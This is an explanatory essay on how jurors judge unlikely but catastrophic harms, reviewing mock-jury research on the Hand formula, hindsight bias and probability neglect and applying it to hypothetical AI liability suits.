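# How jurors weigh low-probability catastrophic evidence in AI liability cases

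## What is a jury asked to decide when the harm was unlikely?

A civil jury is a group of ordinary citizens who settle a dispute between private parties, most often an injured person's claim against another person or a company. Some of these claims follow accidents that looked very unlikely beforehand, such as a derailment on a bridge with a clean safety record or a rare reaction to a vaccine. Jurors in these cases must judge how much care the defendant owed when there was a small chance of a large harm. Psychologists and legal scholars have run experiments on that judgment for more than thirty years. Their findings are now relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because some proposals for governing it would let civil juries decide what a developer should pay for creating a small chance of catastrophe.

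*Psychological Issues in Civil Trials* (Greene, 2009) notes that the vast majority of civil jury trials take place in the United States, where the Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in common-law suits for more than twenty dollars. In England, juries sit in fewer than 1% of civil trials.

In a US trial, the judge decides what the jury may hear. *Empirical analysis of juries in tort cases* (Diamond and Salerno) describes the judge as a gatekeeper who rules on which experts can testify and what they can say. In litigation over whether the drug Bendectin caused birth defects, Judge Kozinski remarked that this role now required judges to resolve disputes among "respected, well-credentialed scientists" on questions where those scientists had no consensus. A judge can also keep a case from the jury altogether. *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* (Lempert, 1999) points out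 that a defendant who can show that a risk was so low that taking it wasn't careless has a right to a directed verdict, a ruling that ends the case. So most of the small risks that jurors weigh are ones a judge thought arguable.

The jury must still decide liability (whether the defendant must answer for the harm) and usually damages (how much money the plaintiff gets). Compensatory damages cover the plaintiff's actual losses, including medical bills, lost income, pain and distress. Punitive damages are an additional sum meant to punish and deter. The law treats liability and compensation as separate questions, so a worse injury should not make the defendant's conduct look more careless, and worse conduct should not raise the compensation. Greene reports experiments in which participants made both errors.

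Large awards are unusual. Diamond and Salerno report that in state courts in 2005, juries decided 90% of tort trials (trials over civil wrongs such as negligent injury) and found for the plaintiff in 51% of them. Fewer than 2% of all tort jury verdicts included punitive damages, and the median punitive award was $55,000. Most disputes never reach trial, but the handbook chapter *Tort law decision-making* (2024) notes that trial decisions still give the parties a framework for negotiating.

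### Negligence, and the arithmetic behind it

How much the probability of an accident matters depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a defendant pays for harm it caused whether or not it was careless. Courts apply this rule to a limited range of activities, and the textbook case is blasting with explosives. The plaintiff has to prove that the blast did the damage, but the blaster is liable even if it took every reasonable precaution against an unlikely accident.

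Negligence is the failure to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken, judged by what could be known at the time. Here probability is central, because reasonable people do not guard against everything. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947) Judge Learned Hand put the idea as a comparison, now known as the Hand formula. The defendant should have taken a precaution if

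B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss.

A fictional railroad case, which comes up repeatedly in the research, shows how this works. In the version that Hastie and Viscusi (1998), in *What Juries Can't Do Well*, describe, a federal safety agency orders a railroad to stop running freight trains over a section of track until the company improves it. The repair would cost $2.3 million. An accident would pollute a river and cause $24 million in losses. Dividing B by L gives the probability at which the repair starts to pay for itself:

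2.3 / 24 ≈ 0.096.

A juror who puts the chance of an accident at 0.25 should find the railroad negligent, because the expected loss is $6 million, well above the cost of the repair. If the juror puts the chance at 0.05, the expected loss is $1.2 million and the juror should not find the railroad negligent.

The calculation is simple, but each input needs care. Hastie and Viscusi don't specify a time period for the probability, and the period changes the answer considerably. If the repair would last twenty years, an accident risk of only 0.5% a year adds up to about 9.5% over that time, which is roughly the threshold. Two jurors who agree about the danger could therefore reach different verdicts if one considers only the next year and the other considers the life of the track.

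Precautions also seldom remove a risk entirely, so Hastie and Viscusi say the comparison should use the *reduction* in probability that the precaution would have achieved. If the repair cut the chance from 0.20 to 0.15, it would save an expected $1.2 million, which would not justify its $2.3 million cost, even though the chance before the repair was twice the simple threshold.

L should be the loss that the company could reasonably have expected, which may differ from the loss that occurred. In one version of the experiment, the damage was $240,000. If that was also the expected loss, B / L is about 9.6. Since no probability can exceed 1, the repair would not be worth its price even if an accident were certain.

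Diamond and Salerno stress that courts do not directly instruct juries to balance costs against benefits in an ordinary negligence case. Judges ask jurors whether the defendant behaved reasonably, and leave "reasonable" largely undefined. The Hand formula is thus a standard researchers use to evaluate verdicts, rather than one jurors are given. A juror whose verdict departs from it may have reasoned badly about the risk, or may have answered the judge's question, which was about fairness between two parties. An experiment that records only verdicts cannot distinguish these explanations, so the better experiments also ask participants for their probability estimates.

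Failing the Hand test is not enough for punitive damages. The usual ground for them, where the defendant did not intend harm, is recklessness. The instruction that Hastie and Viscusi gave their participants, modelled on those in use in courts, had four requirements:

- The defendant was aware of a particular grave danger, and that danger was a "foreseeable and probable effect" of the conduct.
- That danger then came about.
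- The defendant disregarded it in deciding how to act.
- Doing so was a gross departure from ordinary care.

Suppose the railroad's engineers honestly put the chance of an accident at 0.05 when a competent study would have given 0.15. The company fails the Hand test because the expected loss was 0.15 × $24 million, or $3.6 million, which is more than the precaution would have cost. But it was negligent rather than reckless, because it did not consciously choose to run a grave risk. No agreed multiple of the Hand threshold separates negligence from recklessness, and Lempert objects to treating any particular ratio of benefits to costs as the dividing line.

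That objection reflects a disagreement about what punitive damages are for. Hastie and Viscusi treat the jury as a manager of risk, whose awards should push companies towards a sensible level of precaution. Lempert regards punishment of immoral conduct as the main purpose and deterrence as a lesser one. The choice affects what counts as a mistake. A jury managing risk needs to estimate the true probability using everything now known, including the fact that the accident happened. If its job is to punish, it needs to judge what the defendant knew or should have known when it acted, and information that arrived later would distort that judgment.

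### Harm that has happened and harm that has not

The railroad's accident is a realised rare harm, meaning an unlikely harm that has occurred and is the subject of the lawsuit. An AI case of this kind might involve a hospital that uses an AI system to set drug doses. The system handles two million doses without a serious error, then orders a fatal dose, and the patient's family sues the developer for negligence. The jurors already know that the error happened, but they must work out how probable a careful developer would have considered such an error beforehand, and what a further safeguard would have cost and achieved.

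Jurors also see an unrepresentative sample of the evidence. Hastie and Viscusi describe a table with four cells, according to whether a company took enough precautions and whether harm followed. A tort trial draws a single case from the cell with too few precautions and a harmful outcome, although whether the precautions were too few is what the parties dispute. Judge Frank Easterbrook made a similar point about a lawsuit over an escalator's emergency stop button. The person hurt by a sudden stop was in court, while the people an easily found button would save were, in his word, "invisible". The patients whom the dosing system treated correctly would also be absent from court.

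An unrealised catastrophe is a far larger harm that the defendant's conduct made possible but that has not happened. For example, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, might exploit a flaw in a water utility's control software and stop the pumps in one town for an afternoon. Utilities across the country run the same software. A restaurant owner sues over a day's lost trade. That loss is real, small and simple to compensate. To also hold the developer responsible for the nationwide failure that might have followed, the jury has to estimate how likely that failure was and how much harm it would have done, though no one has seen it happen. The outage is evidence that the danger exists, but the jury cannot tell from it how close the larger failure came.

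Some unlikely harms have a long record from which their probability can be estimated closely. Lempert gives the example of a vaccine used 20 million times with one serious reaction in every 50,000 doses. Those 400 reactions are enough for an expert to state the risk with some confidence and for a jury to check its impressions against the count. There is less data on the dosing system, but there is some. The probability of a catastrophe that has never occurred has to come from models and expert opinion, and the product P × L is very sensitive to that estimate. A one-in-a-million chance of a $1 trillion loss has an expected cost of $1 million. If another expert puts the chance at one in ten thousand, the expected cost is $100 million. Jurors have little everyday experience to help them choose between those two estimates.

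Jurors are likely to make different errors depending on whether the harm has happened. If it has, the main worry is that knowing about the accident makes it look more probable than it did beforehand. If the catastrophe is only threatened, there is no known outcome to distort the estimate, but jurors may dismiss a very small probability or react to the horror of the possible outcome almost regardless of the odds. Evidence of the first error therefore doesn't show how a jury would assess the risk of a disaster that has not occurred.

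Compensation cannot cover a loss that nobody has suffered, so proposals to make AI developers pay for catastrophes that did not happen have to use another kind of payment, such as punitive damages. But the jury instruction in the railroad study would allow punishment only for a danger that had come about. Under that instruction, the jury could punish the developer for recklessness about one town's pumps, but not for the national failure alone, which did not happen.

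### How mock-jury studies work

Researchers can rarely watch real juries deliberate, because federal law and most states prohibit recording deliberations. Diamond and Salerno describe one substantial exception, the Arizona Jury Project, in which the court, lawyers, litigants and jurors let a research team film 50 civil trials and their deliberations. Most of what psychologists know about jurors and risk comes from mock jurors, research participants who read or watch a case and decide it as a juror would.

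Researchers usually prepare versions of a case that differ in one detail and randomly assign participants to them. If the groups reach different verdicts, that detail is the likely cause. Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, did this with the railroad case, showing a videotaped summary to citizens eligible for jury service. A third of them, the foresight group, heard of no accident and judged whether the company should have to obey the order to stop its trains. The rest, the hindsight group, learned of the accident and judged whether the company was liable for punitive damages, and they were much harsher than the foresight group.

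The inference is only as good as the match between the versions. Lempert, who obtained the study materials from Hastie, found that the hindsight participants had also read that the railroad had already been found negligent, which might itself have nudged them towards blame. In a reply, Hastie and Viscusi (2002), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, rejected this criticism, and argued that flaws in the wording could not explain a gap between jurors and judges, because both had received the same materials. That defends the comparison with judges. It does less for the size of the hindsight effect among jurors, which is the number people tend to quote. (Exxon, which faced a $5 billion punitive award over the Exxon Valdez oil spill, helped to fund Hastie and Viscusi's research. Lempert took this as a reason to examine the work closely, not to dismiss it.)

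Nearly all such experiments are also limited by their short materials. The railroad video ran for fifteen minutes, from a script of under 3,000 words. In a real trial, the defence would spend much of its time reconstructing what the company knew before the accident, and Lempert suspects that immersion in such evidence could reduce the effect of hindsight. Participants also usually decide alone. Hastie and Viscusi accept that this is a good reason for caution, though they cite research suggesting that discussion rarely corrects a strong individual bias.

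No real money changes hands in a mock trial, and mock jurors who know their verdict has no consequences may weigh the evidence less thoroughly than jurors who must face the parties in open court. *Jurors of the Absurd?* (Bornstein and McCabe, 2005) quotes a complaint by other psychologists that nobody would study how heavy objects feel by asking people to imagine lifting a two-pound weight.

Experiments can partly show how much these shortcuts matter. *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations* (Bornstein, 1999) reviewed twenty years of them. According to the summary in *Comparing Legal Factfinders* (MacCoun, 2005), it made little systematic difference whether participants were students or other adults, or whether they read the case or watched it. The evidence on real consequences is poor. A few experimenters had led some participants to believe that they were deciding an actual case. These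 participants were harsher than mock jurors in some studies, more lenient in others and no different in the rest. Nobody had studied the question again since 1986. The findings are reassuring about students and written summaries, but they do not answer Lempert's point about days of contested testimony on how likely an accident had seemed, which none of these formats includes.

MacCoun's earlier commentary, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, argues that simulations can show that a bias exists but are unsuitable for estimating how large it is in actual trials. That limit applies to most of this literature. If knowledge of an accident doubles the share of mock jurors who vote against a company, that is good evidence that such knowledge can move verdicts, but weak evidence that it doubles that share in court.

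Data from real trials would be the natural check on the experiments, but court records rarely show what caused a verdict, and the cases that reach a jury are not a fair sample because the parties choose which ones to settle. Research on criminal juries has met similar difficulties. Ross (2024) notes in *Mock juries, real trials* that some of the most prominent recent programmes reached opposing conclusions. Records on catastrophic risk are even scarcer. By Diamond and Salerno's figures, about one in 300 tort jury verdicts included a punitive award of $1 million or more, and few of those can have depended on a remote chance of disaster, so most of the evidence has to come from experiments.

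## Does knowing that the accident happened make it seem more likely?

People who know how an event turned out tend to rate that outcome as having been more likely beforehand than people who don't know, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975, and other researchers have since found it in settings including surgeons' case reviews and voters' election predictions. A separate bias, the outcome effect, is the tendency to judge the same conduct more harshly because it ended badly, whether or not the estimate of the risk changes. Both can arise in a negligence trial because jurors know the accident happened but must judge a precaution by what the defendant could have known beforehand.

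### The drawbridge experiment

Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) was the first study to look for hindsight bias in an ordinary negligence suit. In its invented case, the city of Duluth had built a drawbridge over a river that usually freezes from December to April. No boats pass in those months, so the city could save money by leaving the bridge unstaffed. But ice or debris might jam under the lowered bridge, dam the river and flood the land upstream. A winter operator who could raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do about $1 million of damage. By the Hand formula, the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

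Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates listened to one of three versions of a thirty-minute recording with slides. In the foresight version, a city planning committee was deciding whether to hire the operator. In the hindsight version, the city had decided against it, and during the bridge's first winter a barge broke loose, lodged under the bridge among chunks of ice and caused a flood that damaged a bakery, which sued. The third version was the same trial, except that the judge also warned about hindsight. The same actors played the matching parts in each version, and the testimony of the six witnesses was nearly identical across versions.

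That testimony left room for disagreement. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, or 8.3% of them, but had never risen as high as the new bridge. The current dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters. A retired inspector estimated that four or five had broken loose in 40 years, but couldn't recall the occasions. All participants were told to decide by the 10% threshold. Those in the trial versions were also told to use the probability that the city could have estimated when it made its decision.

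In the foresight group, 6 of 25 participants (24%) would have hired the operator. In the two trial versions combined, 29 of 51 (57%) found the city liable for not hiring one. So most of the participants who knew about the flood judged the city negligent for a choice that about three-quarters of the foresight group would have made.

The judge's warning made no visible difference. The judge reminded participants that hindsight is "always 20/20" and asked them to think of ways events might have gone differently. With the warning, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% without it. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

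Participants also estimated the yearly probability of a flood, and those who knew about the accident gave higher estimates. Kamin and Rachlinski don't report overall averages, but the averages they give for each verdict imply about 9% in foresight and 13% in hindsight. The 10% threshold lies between these two figures, so a small shift in the estimate went with more than twice as many verdicts against the city.

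The estimates may not have caused the verdicts. Many participants chose round numbers on either side of the threshold (14 people said 5%, and 11 said 15%). Among people who reached the same verdict, the foresight and hindsight groups gave almost the same estimates. Some participants may have decided first whether the city was to blame and then picked a number to match. Kamin and Rachlinski accept that their data can't rule this out.

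The experiment cannot show which group was closer to the truth, since the river is fictional. Kamin and Rachlinski mention a possible "foresight bias", in which people underrate the likelihood of events that have not yet happened. Besides the flood, the versions differed in the decision being made, since a planning committee decides how to spend public money and a jury decides whom to blame. The trial recordings left out the usual instruction that the plaintiff must prove the case, which may have made verdicts against the city more common than they would be in court.

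### The railroad experiment with jurors and judges

The railroad experiment was larger and included judges. Hastie and Viscusi report results from 277 adults recruited by a survey firm and 95 state judges who were about to attend a course in law and economics.

Among lay participants, 33% of the foresight group decided against the railroad by upholding the order to stop its trains, and 67% of the hindsight group did so by finding it liable for punitive damages. Among judges, the figures were 15% and 25%. This difference was not statistically significant, though Hastie and Viscusi expected it would be in a larger sample. Lay participants' average estimate of the chance of a serious accident was 0.34 in the foresight group and 0.59 in the hindsight group. The judges' averages were 0.20 and 0.36.

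Learning that an accident had happened was enough to produce harsher verdicts, and the size of the loss hardly mattered. Lay participants in the hindsight condition ruled against the railroad 66% of the time when the accident had cost $240,000 and 68% of the time when it had cost $24 million.

Hastie and Viscusi concluded that decisions about punitive damages would be better left to judges. Lempert then obtained unpublished figures from Hastie, which showed that the main result for "mock jurors" combined two groups. Half of the lay participants had taken the role of a juror giving a verdict, while the other half had given their opinion as citizens.

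| Group | Against the railroad: foresight | Against the railroad: hindsight | Estimated chance of accident: foresight | Estimated chance of accident: hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juror role | 37% | 59% | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Citizen role | 29% | 75% | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Judges | 15% | 25% | 0.20 | 0.36 |

Only the participants in the juror role were properly mock jurors. Their verdicts moved by 22 percentage points, compared with 34 in the pooled figures. With groups of 51 and 87, a 22-point shift is still too large to put down to chance. Lempert was unsure why the two roles differed so much. He suggested that thinking as a juror may itself limit hindsight bias, or that people become more cautious when their role carries consequences. If either is right, real jurors might be less affected than the participants were.

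The figures also weaken the case for preferring judges to jurors. The jurors' verdicts moved about twice as far as the judges' in percentage points (22 against 10), but the judges' verdicts moved slightly further relative to their starting point (a rise of 67% against 59%). The two measures favour different groups because the judges started from a much lower base.

Odds give a fairer comparison. A probability of 0.20 is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If we treat each group's average as one person's estimate, the jurors' odds of an accident rose from 0.59 to 1.27 and the judges' from 0.25 to 0.56, so both slightly more than doubled. On the measure closest to hindsight bias itself, judges and jurors reacted to the accident by about the same amount, but the judges had thought it less likely to begin with. That may reflect their experience on the bench or, as Lempert suspected, who signs up for a course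 in law and economics. *When Being Wise After the Event Results in Injustice* (Oeberst and Goeckenjan, 2016) later also reported hindsight bias in judges' assessments of negligence.

### Lempert's objections to the design

Lempert's more serious complaint was that the foresight and hindsight groups differed in too many ways besides knowledge of the accident. The foresight group acted as a regulator, while the hindsight group was punishing a company. Someone who dislikes government orders to private businesses might side with the railroad in the foresight group without thinking the track was safe.

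The two groups also read different facts. The foresight group read that derailments usually do little damage, that most of the cars on these trains were empty, and that the loaded ones mostly carried dry goods such as gravel and coal. But many trains included a single tank car of detergent, which could disrupt a trout hatchery if it fell into the river and was punctured. The hindsight group wasn't told that derailments usually do little damage. It read that the punctured car had been carrying 19,000 gallons of detergent and that the hatchery was "devastated and may never recover". Both groups read that no train had derailed at the bridge in twenty years, but this fact appeared twice in the foresight materials and once in the hindsight materials.

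These differences would push the hindsight group towards a higher estimate of the risk of serious harm even if nobody had hindsight bias. Only the hindsight group was told that the railroad had already been found negligent, which would also push its estimate up. Lempert concluded that the experiment could not show how much of the gap came from hindsight. He thought jurors probably do have the bias, since almost everyone else does.

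The 2002 reply by Hastie and Viscusi addresses only part of this. They defended their views on punitive damages and deliberation, and pointed out that a peer-reviewed journal had since published the experiment, but they chose not to rebut the criticisms of their methods in detail. They also wrote that the hindsight group had "exactly the same information" apart from the accident, but the passages Lempert quotes from the materials contradict this. They repeated the pooled figures of 33% and 67% without discussing the smaller shift among people in the juror role.

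The best argument remains that judges and jurors had read the same materials, but the wording may not have affected them equally. A judge knows that a finding of negligence does not establish recklessness, while a lay reader may take it as a strong hint of recklessness.

The drawbridge experiment is the better evidence that the effect exists, because its testimony barely changed between versions. Simpler experiments also support it. For example, Kneer and Skoczeń found in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* that harmful outcomes raised estimates of how probable the harm had been. The size of the effect in a real trial is unknown.

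These experiments also don't show how hindsight affects an estimate that began at one in a million, and this limit matters more for catastrophic risk. Neither the drawbridge case nor the railroad case involved a very small probability. The threshold was about 10% in both, and the foresight participants in the juror role put the chance of a serious railroad accident above one in three.

### When it is rational to learn from an accident

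Calling the effect a bias assumes that the people who knew about the accident got the answer wrong. Lempert questioned this assumption too. He thought estimates of the danger of launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather were probably far more accurate after it exploded than before. An accident is evidence about the risk, so ignoring it would be a mistake.

How much a person should learn depends on how uncertain they were. Suppose a juror has several probabilities in mind for the accident, some more plausible than others. Let m be their weighted average, which is the juror's best single estimate, and let v be their variance, a measure of how widely they are spread. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, says that after one accident each candidate probability p should gain weight in proportion to p. The new average is therefore the average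 of p² divided by the average of p:

(m² + v) / m = m + v/m.

If the juror was certain about the probability, the accident should not change the juror's estimate. The more uncertain the juror was, relative to the original estimate, the more the estimate should rise.

This makes the experimental results look like weaker evidence of bias. Someone who thought 3% and 15% were equally plausible probabilities for the Duluth flood would start with an estimate of 9% and should move to 13% after learning that it happened, which matches the difference between the two groups in that experiment. Someone torn between 10% and 64% for the railroad accident should move from 37% to 57%, almost the same as the mock jurors' shift. Neither research team asked participants how uncertain they were, so the size of the shift alone doesn't show that anyone overreacted.

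Lempert suggested that a case with a well-established accident rate, such as his vaccine example, would be a better test. One more reaction to the vaccine should barely change the estimated risk, so a jury that raised its estimate noticeably would be making an error. He also suspected that a known rate would help jurors resist hindsight bias.

However, participants in both experiments were told to judge the risk from the position of the city or the railroad *before* the accident. Learning how dangerous the track really was does not change what the railroad knew then. Using Challenger as an example, Hastie and Viscusi argued that it would be unfair to judge the launch decision by lessons from the disaster.

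The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias* (2019) that even this backward-looking judgment should often change, for two reasons. First, a juror rarely has all the evidence that the defendant had. A long-serving railroad employee has seen and heard things that no summary of the case can convey. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, so a derailment makes it somewhat more likely that the employees had seen signs of danger.

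The second reason applies even when the juror has the same evidence, because people can be unsure what their evidence shows. Hedden imagines someone analysing data on a chemical and a rare cancer who can't remember how to write one step of the formula. One version gives an exposed person a 0.999 chance of cancer and the other gives 0.001. If an exposed person then develops the disease, the analyst should be almost certain that the first version was correct. The analyst has learned how to read the same data. A juror who has heard two engineers disagree about the same inspection report is in a similar position.

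Hedden's argument supports some upward revision but doesn't establish how much. He accepts that people may revise too far or for bad reasons, such as wanting a tidy explanation. His first reason should carry less weight in court than in a psychology experiment, because a plaintiff can usually obtain the company's internal documents and question its employees under oath. This can give the jury direct evidence of what the company knew, so it needs to infer less from the accident.

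Gerken (2024), in *Assessing the Evidence for Outcome Bias and Hindsight Bias*, disputes the charge against psychologists. He argues that researchers often already recognise the principles behind Hedden's argument and account for them when designing and interpreting studies, and that ample evidence of real bias remains. Some of that evidence concerns memory. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, count distorted memory as one of three components of the bias, alongside beliefs about how likely the event was and about one's own ability to predict it. In one classic type of study, people make a prediction, learn the result and then remember their prediction as more accurate than it was. This is a mistake even though the result may be good evidence about the world.

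Legal scholars have long disagreed about how courts should treat hindsight. Sanchirico (2003), in *Finding Error*, believed that hindsight distorts judgments of what other people should have expected, but argued that the research applied to courts had not properly separated this distortion from the sensible use of outcomes as evidence. Wittlin (2016), in *Hindsight Evidence*, went further and proposed treating the outcome as its own category of evidence, since a bad result can be a sign of a bad decision. A judge would then consider how much the accident reveals about the defendant's choice before deciding how the jury may use it.

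This exchange best supports the view that some of the hindsight effect is reasonable and some probably isn't, and that the two best-known liability experiments cannot measure how much of it is reasonable. A juror may properly use the accident as a clue to what the defendant knew or could have discovered, but it is an error to assume the danger was obvious beforehand only because it is obvious now.

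### From the accident to blame

Changes in estimated probability matter in court because they affect how careless the defendant seems. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023) examined that link in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, using a story about a man named Garmess who comes home, hears noises upstairs and goes to investigate. In their second experiment, with 241 participants, Garmess carries a gun, a baseball bat or nothing. He either disturbs a burglar, who is unharmed, or accidentally kills a family friend.

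Participants rated Garmess's negligence from 0 to 10. The average was 5.45 when the friend died and 3.41 when the burglar was unharmed, even though Garmess made the same decision with the same information. The outcome made no significant difference when Garmess was unarmed. A bad outcome therefore made his conduct look more careless only when that conduct was risky.

Each additional point of perceived severity went with 0.35 points more blame. When Nobes and colleagues controlled for how negligent participants thought Garmess was and how far they thought he had caused the outcome, the direct effect was only 0.07, which could have been due to chance. For punishment, the total effect was 0.44, and a direct effect of 0.24 remained after the same adjustment. People seemed to blame Garmess for his carelessness, but to punish him for the death as well.

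The statistics cannot fully establish whether participants judged Garmess negligent before they blamed him. Some may have wanted to blame him first and rated him as negligent to justify it. Nobes and colleagues think this less likely, because changing the weapon changed the negligence ratings independently of the outcome, but they allow that judgments of blame and negligence may influence each other. They also suggest that much of the outcome's effect is reasonable updating, because participants who read that the intruder was a friend had to consider a possibility that may never have occurred to the others.

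When the burglar was unharmed, most participants gave Garmess little or no punishment, almost regardless of how negligent they thought he was. If jurors think the same way, they may be reluctant to award punitive damages for a disaster that a developer narrowly avoided, even if they consider the developer reckless. This extrapolates from online ratings of a man with a gun, and a trial over a company's conduct could go differently.

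Hindsight may change probability estimates without changing judgments of negligence. Dixon (2025), in *The Detrimental Effect of Hindsight, Culpable Causation, and Gender Biases*, a thesis at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, gave 245 American participants a story about a father, his aggressive son and a gun at home. Participants who also read that the son had taken the gun to school and shot a classmate rated this outcome as more likely than the others did (3.56 against 2.91 on a six-point scale). Dixon concludes that hindsight did not affect perceptions of negligence and culpability.

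Only the first half of that conclusion is well supported. Dixon told every participant about the shooting before asking for a prison sentence, so the sentences can't show what difference knowing about it made. The thesis also reports no comparison of responsibility ratings between people who had read the outcome beforehand and people who had not.

Dixon also found that leaving the gun safe unlocked added about two and a half years to the father's average sentence but did not make participants think a school shooting was more likely. They punished him for carelessness, apparently without connecting it to the risk. The Hand formula depends on that connection, because a precaution is worth taking only for the harm it is expected to prevent.

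### An AI accident with no track record

Courts will find hindsight bias hardest to identify in the first accident of its kind, because there is no accident rate to check the jury's estimate against. Suppose that before the release of the AI agent that stops a town's water pumps, experts thought the yearly chance of such an incident was either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, and that an incident then happened in the first year. The table shows how far Bayes' rule would raise the estimate, depending on how much weight the experts gave the higher figure.

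| Weight on the 1-in-100 figure | Estimate before | Estimate after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.51% | 0.99% | about 2 times |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.92% | about 8 times |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.51% | about 25 times |

The more confident the experts had been that the system was safe, the more the accident should change their minds. A juror whose estimate rises eightfold may therefore have revised it by the right amount, or may have been swayed by hindsight. Nobody can tell which without knowing the correct starting weights, which the expert witnesses will dispute.

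Even a juror who updates perfectly can reach the wrong verdict. Suppose the incident caused a foreseeable $50 million in losses, and a safeguard costing $200,000 a year would have prevented it. With 10% of the weight on the higher risk estimate, the expected yearly loss before the accident was about $55,000, so the Hand formula did not require the safeguard. After the accident, the same calculation gives about $459,000, and leaving the safeguard out looks plainly negligent. The $459,000 figure is the right one for deciding whether to install the safeguard now, but the developer's earlier decision should be judged by the $55,000 figure, provided that a careful developer would also have given the higher estimate only 10% of the weight.

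The main dispute is likely to be whether competent testing would have exposed the danger. The plaintiff will say that it would have, and the accident may help to show this. If investigators trace the accident to a flaw that a routine test would have caught, the jury learns something about what the developer should have known. If it came from a combination of circumstances that no existing test covered, the jury learns much less about the developer's care, even though the harm is the same.

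Hastie and Viscusi argued that courts should be more lenient when a risk is poorly understood, because it is harder to choose precautions against it, and they feared that jurors would be harsher. Lempert replied that leniency would reward companies for staying ignorant. A company can reduce its uncertainty through research and monitoring, so he thought courts could sensibly hold it to the higher estimate unless it showed that finding out more was impossible or too expensive. His argument seems especially strong for AI developers, who control access to their systems and can run tests that outsiders cannot, but it is weaker for risks that no available test could have revealed.

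The drawbridge and railroad experiments measured only judgments about the kind of accident that had occurred. They did not test whether a small accident, such as the outage in one town, would also lead jurors to overestimate the chance of a much larger one, such as a nationwide failure.

The most useful evidence would date from before the accident. Test results, near-miss reports and written risk estimates can show what the developer knew and how uncertain it was. If the developer kept no such records, the jury will have to rely on expert witnesses to reconstruct that uncertainty, and those witnesses also know that the accident happened.

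## Do jurors ignore how small a probability is, or give it too much weight?

The drawbridge and railroad cases involved risks of around 10%. The risk of a catastrophe may be thousands of times smaller, and researchers disagree about how lay people handle such small probabilities. According to one line of research, people react to how terrible an outcome would be and barely register how unlikely it is. But in a newer set of mock-juror experiments, the probability of harm consistently affected judgments of negligence, while the size of the loss usually did not.

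Ignoring how small a probability is and giving it too much weight can be the same mistake. Someone who treats one-in-a-thousand and one-in-a-million risks alike, as things that "could happen", ignores the difference between them and probably gives the one-in-a-million risk far too much weight.

### The evidence for probability neglect

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002) argues that when an outcome provokes strong emotion, people focus on the outcome and give little thought to its likelihood. In one of his surveys, law students stated the most they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Students who read about a risk ten times larger offered more, but far less than ten times as much. The amounts varied even less with the risk when the question described the cancer in gruesome detail.

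Sunstein was building on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. In that theory, people don't multiply an outcome by its probability p. They multiply it by a decision weight w(p), which is too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the weights for losses as

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69).

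On this curve, a 1% chance of a loss counts as if it were about 4%, and a 99% chance as if it were about 95%. The curve is steep near 0% and 100% and fairly flat in between.

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, proposed that the probability-weighting curve bends more when the outcome stirs emotion. In one experiment, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. 35% chose the kiss when they were certain to receive their choice, and 70% did when they had only a 1% chance of receiving it. Another experiment was closer to a lawsuit because it involved harm. The median offer to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock was $7, and the offer to avoid a 99% chance was only $10. For a $20 cash penalty, the offers were $1 and $18, which tracked the change in probability much more closely.

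*Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), which repeated well-known psychology experiments in many laboratories, did not reproduce the kiss result. Among 7,218 people, 47% chose the kiss when it was unlikely and 51% when it was certain, a tiny difference in the opposite direction from the original. The original estimate was also very imprecise, with a margin of error running from almost no effect to an enormous one. The replication atlas kept by FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, lists no other attempt to repeat the original paper's experiments.

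Klein and colleagues did not retest the electric shock experiment, so the claim that fear makes people ignore probability has lost some support but has not been refuted. It would be unwise to base a theory of jury behaviour on the 2001 paper alone.

### Paying extra for certainty

People will pay extra to eliminate a risk completely, and this habit could affect negligence verdicts. In a survey published in 1987, W. Kip Viscusi, Wesley Magat and Joel Huber asked parents about a household insecticide that caused two kinds of poisoning, each at a rate of 15 per 10,000 bottles sold. Parents would pay an extra $2.38 a bottle to cut both rates to 5, and an extra $8.09 to cut them to zero. So they valued removing the last 5 poisonings of each kind at $5.71, more than twice what they would pay to remove the first 10.

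The Hand formula does not account for this preference. A juror who shares it may be too quick to condemn a company for omitting a precaution that would have eliminated a small risk, and too forgiving when the omitted precaution would have halved a large one.

The other habit is ambiguity aversion, a dislike of risks whose probability is unknown. The standard demonstration, which Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, uses two urns of red and black balls. One holds 50 of each colour and the other holds an unknown mixture. Most people prefer to bet on the urn with the known mixture, whichever colour they bet on, even though they have no reason to think the other urn holds fewer balls of that colour.

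Jurors also face an ambiguous probability when experts disagree. Suppose two equally credible experts estimate the yearly chance of a disaster, one at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 1,000,000. The average is about 1 in 20,000, and for a single decision the Hand formula treats this the same as a well-established risk of 1 in 20,000. Someone averse to ambiguity would see the disputed risk as worse. If jurors react this way, they would tend to be harsher on new technologies than on familiar ones with the same expected loss.

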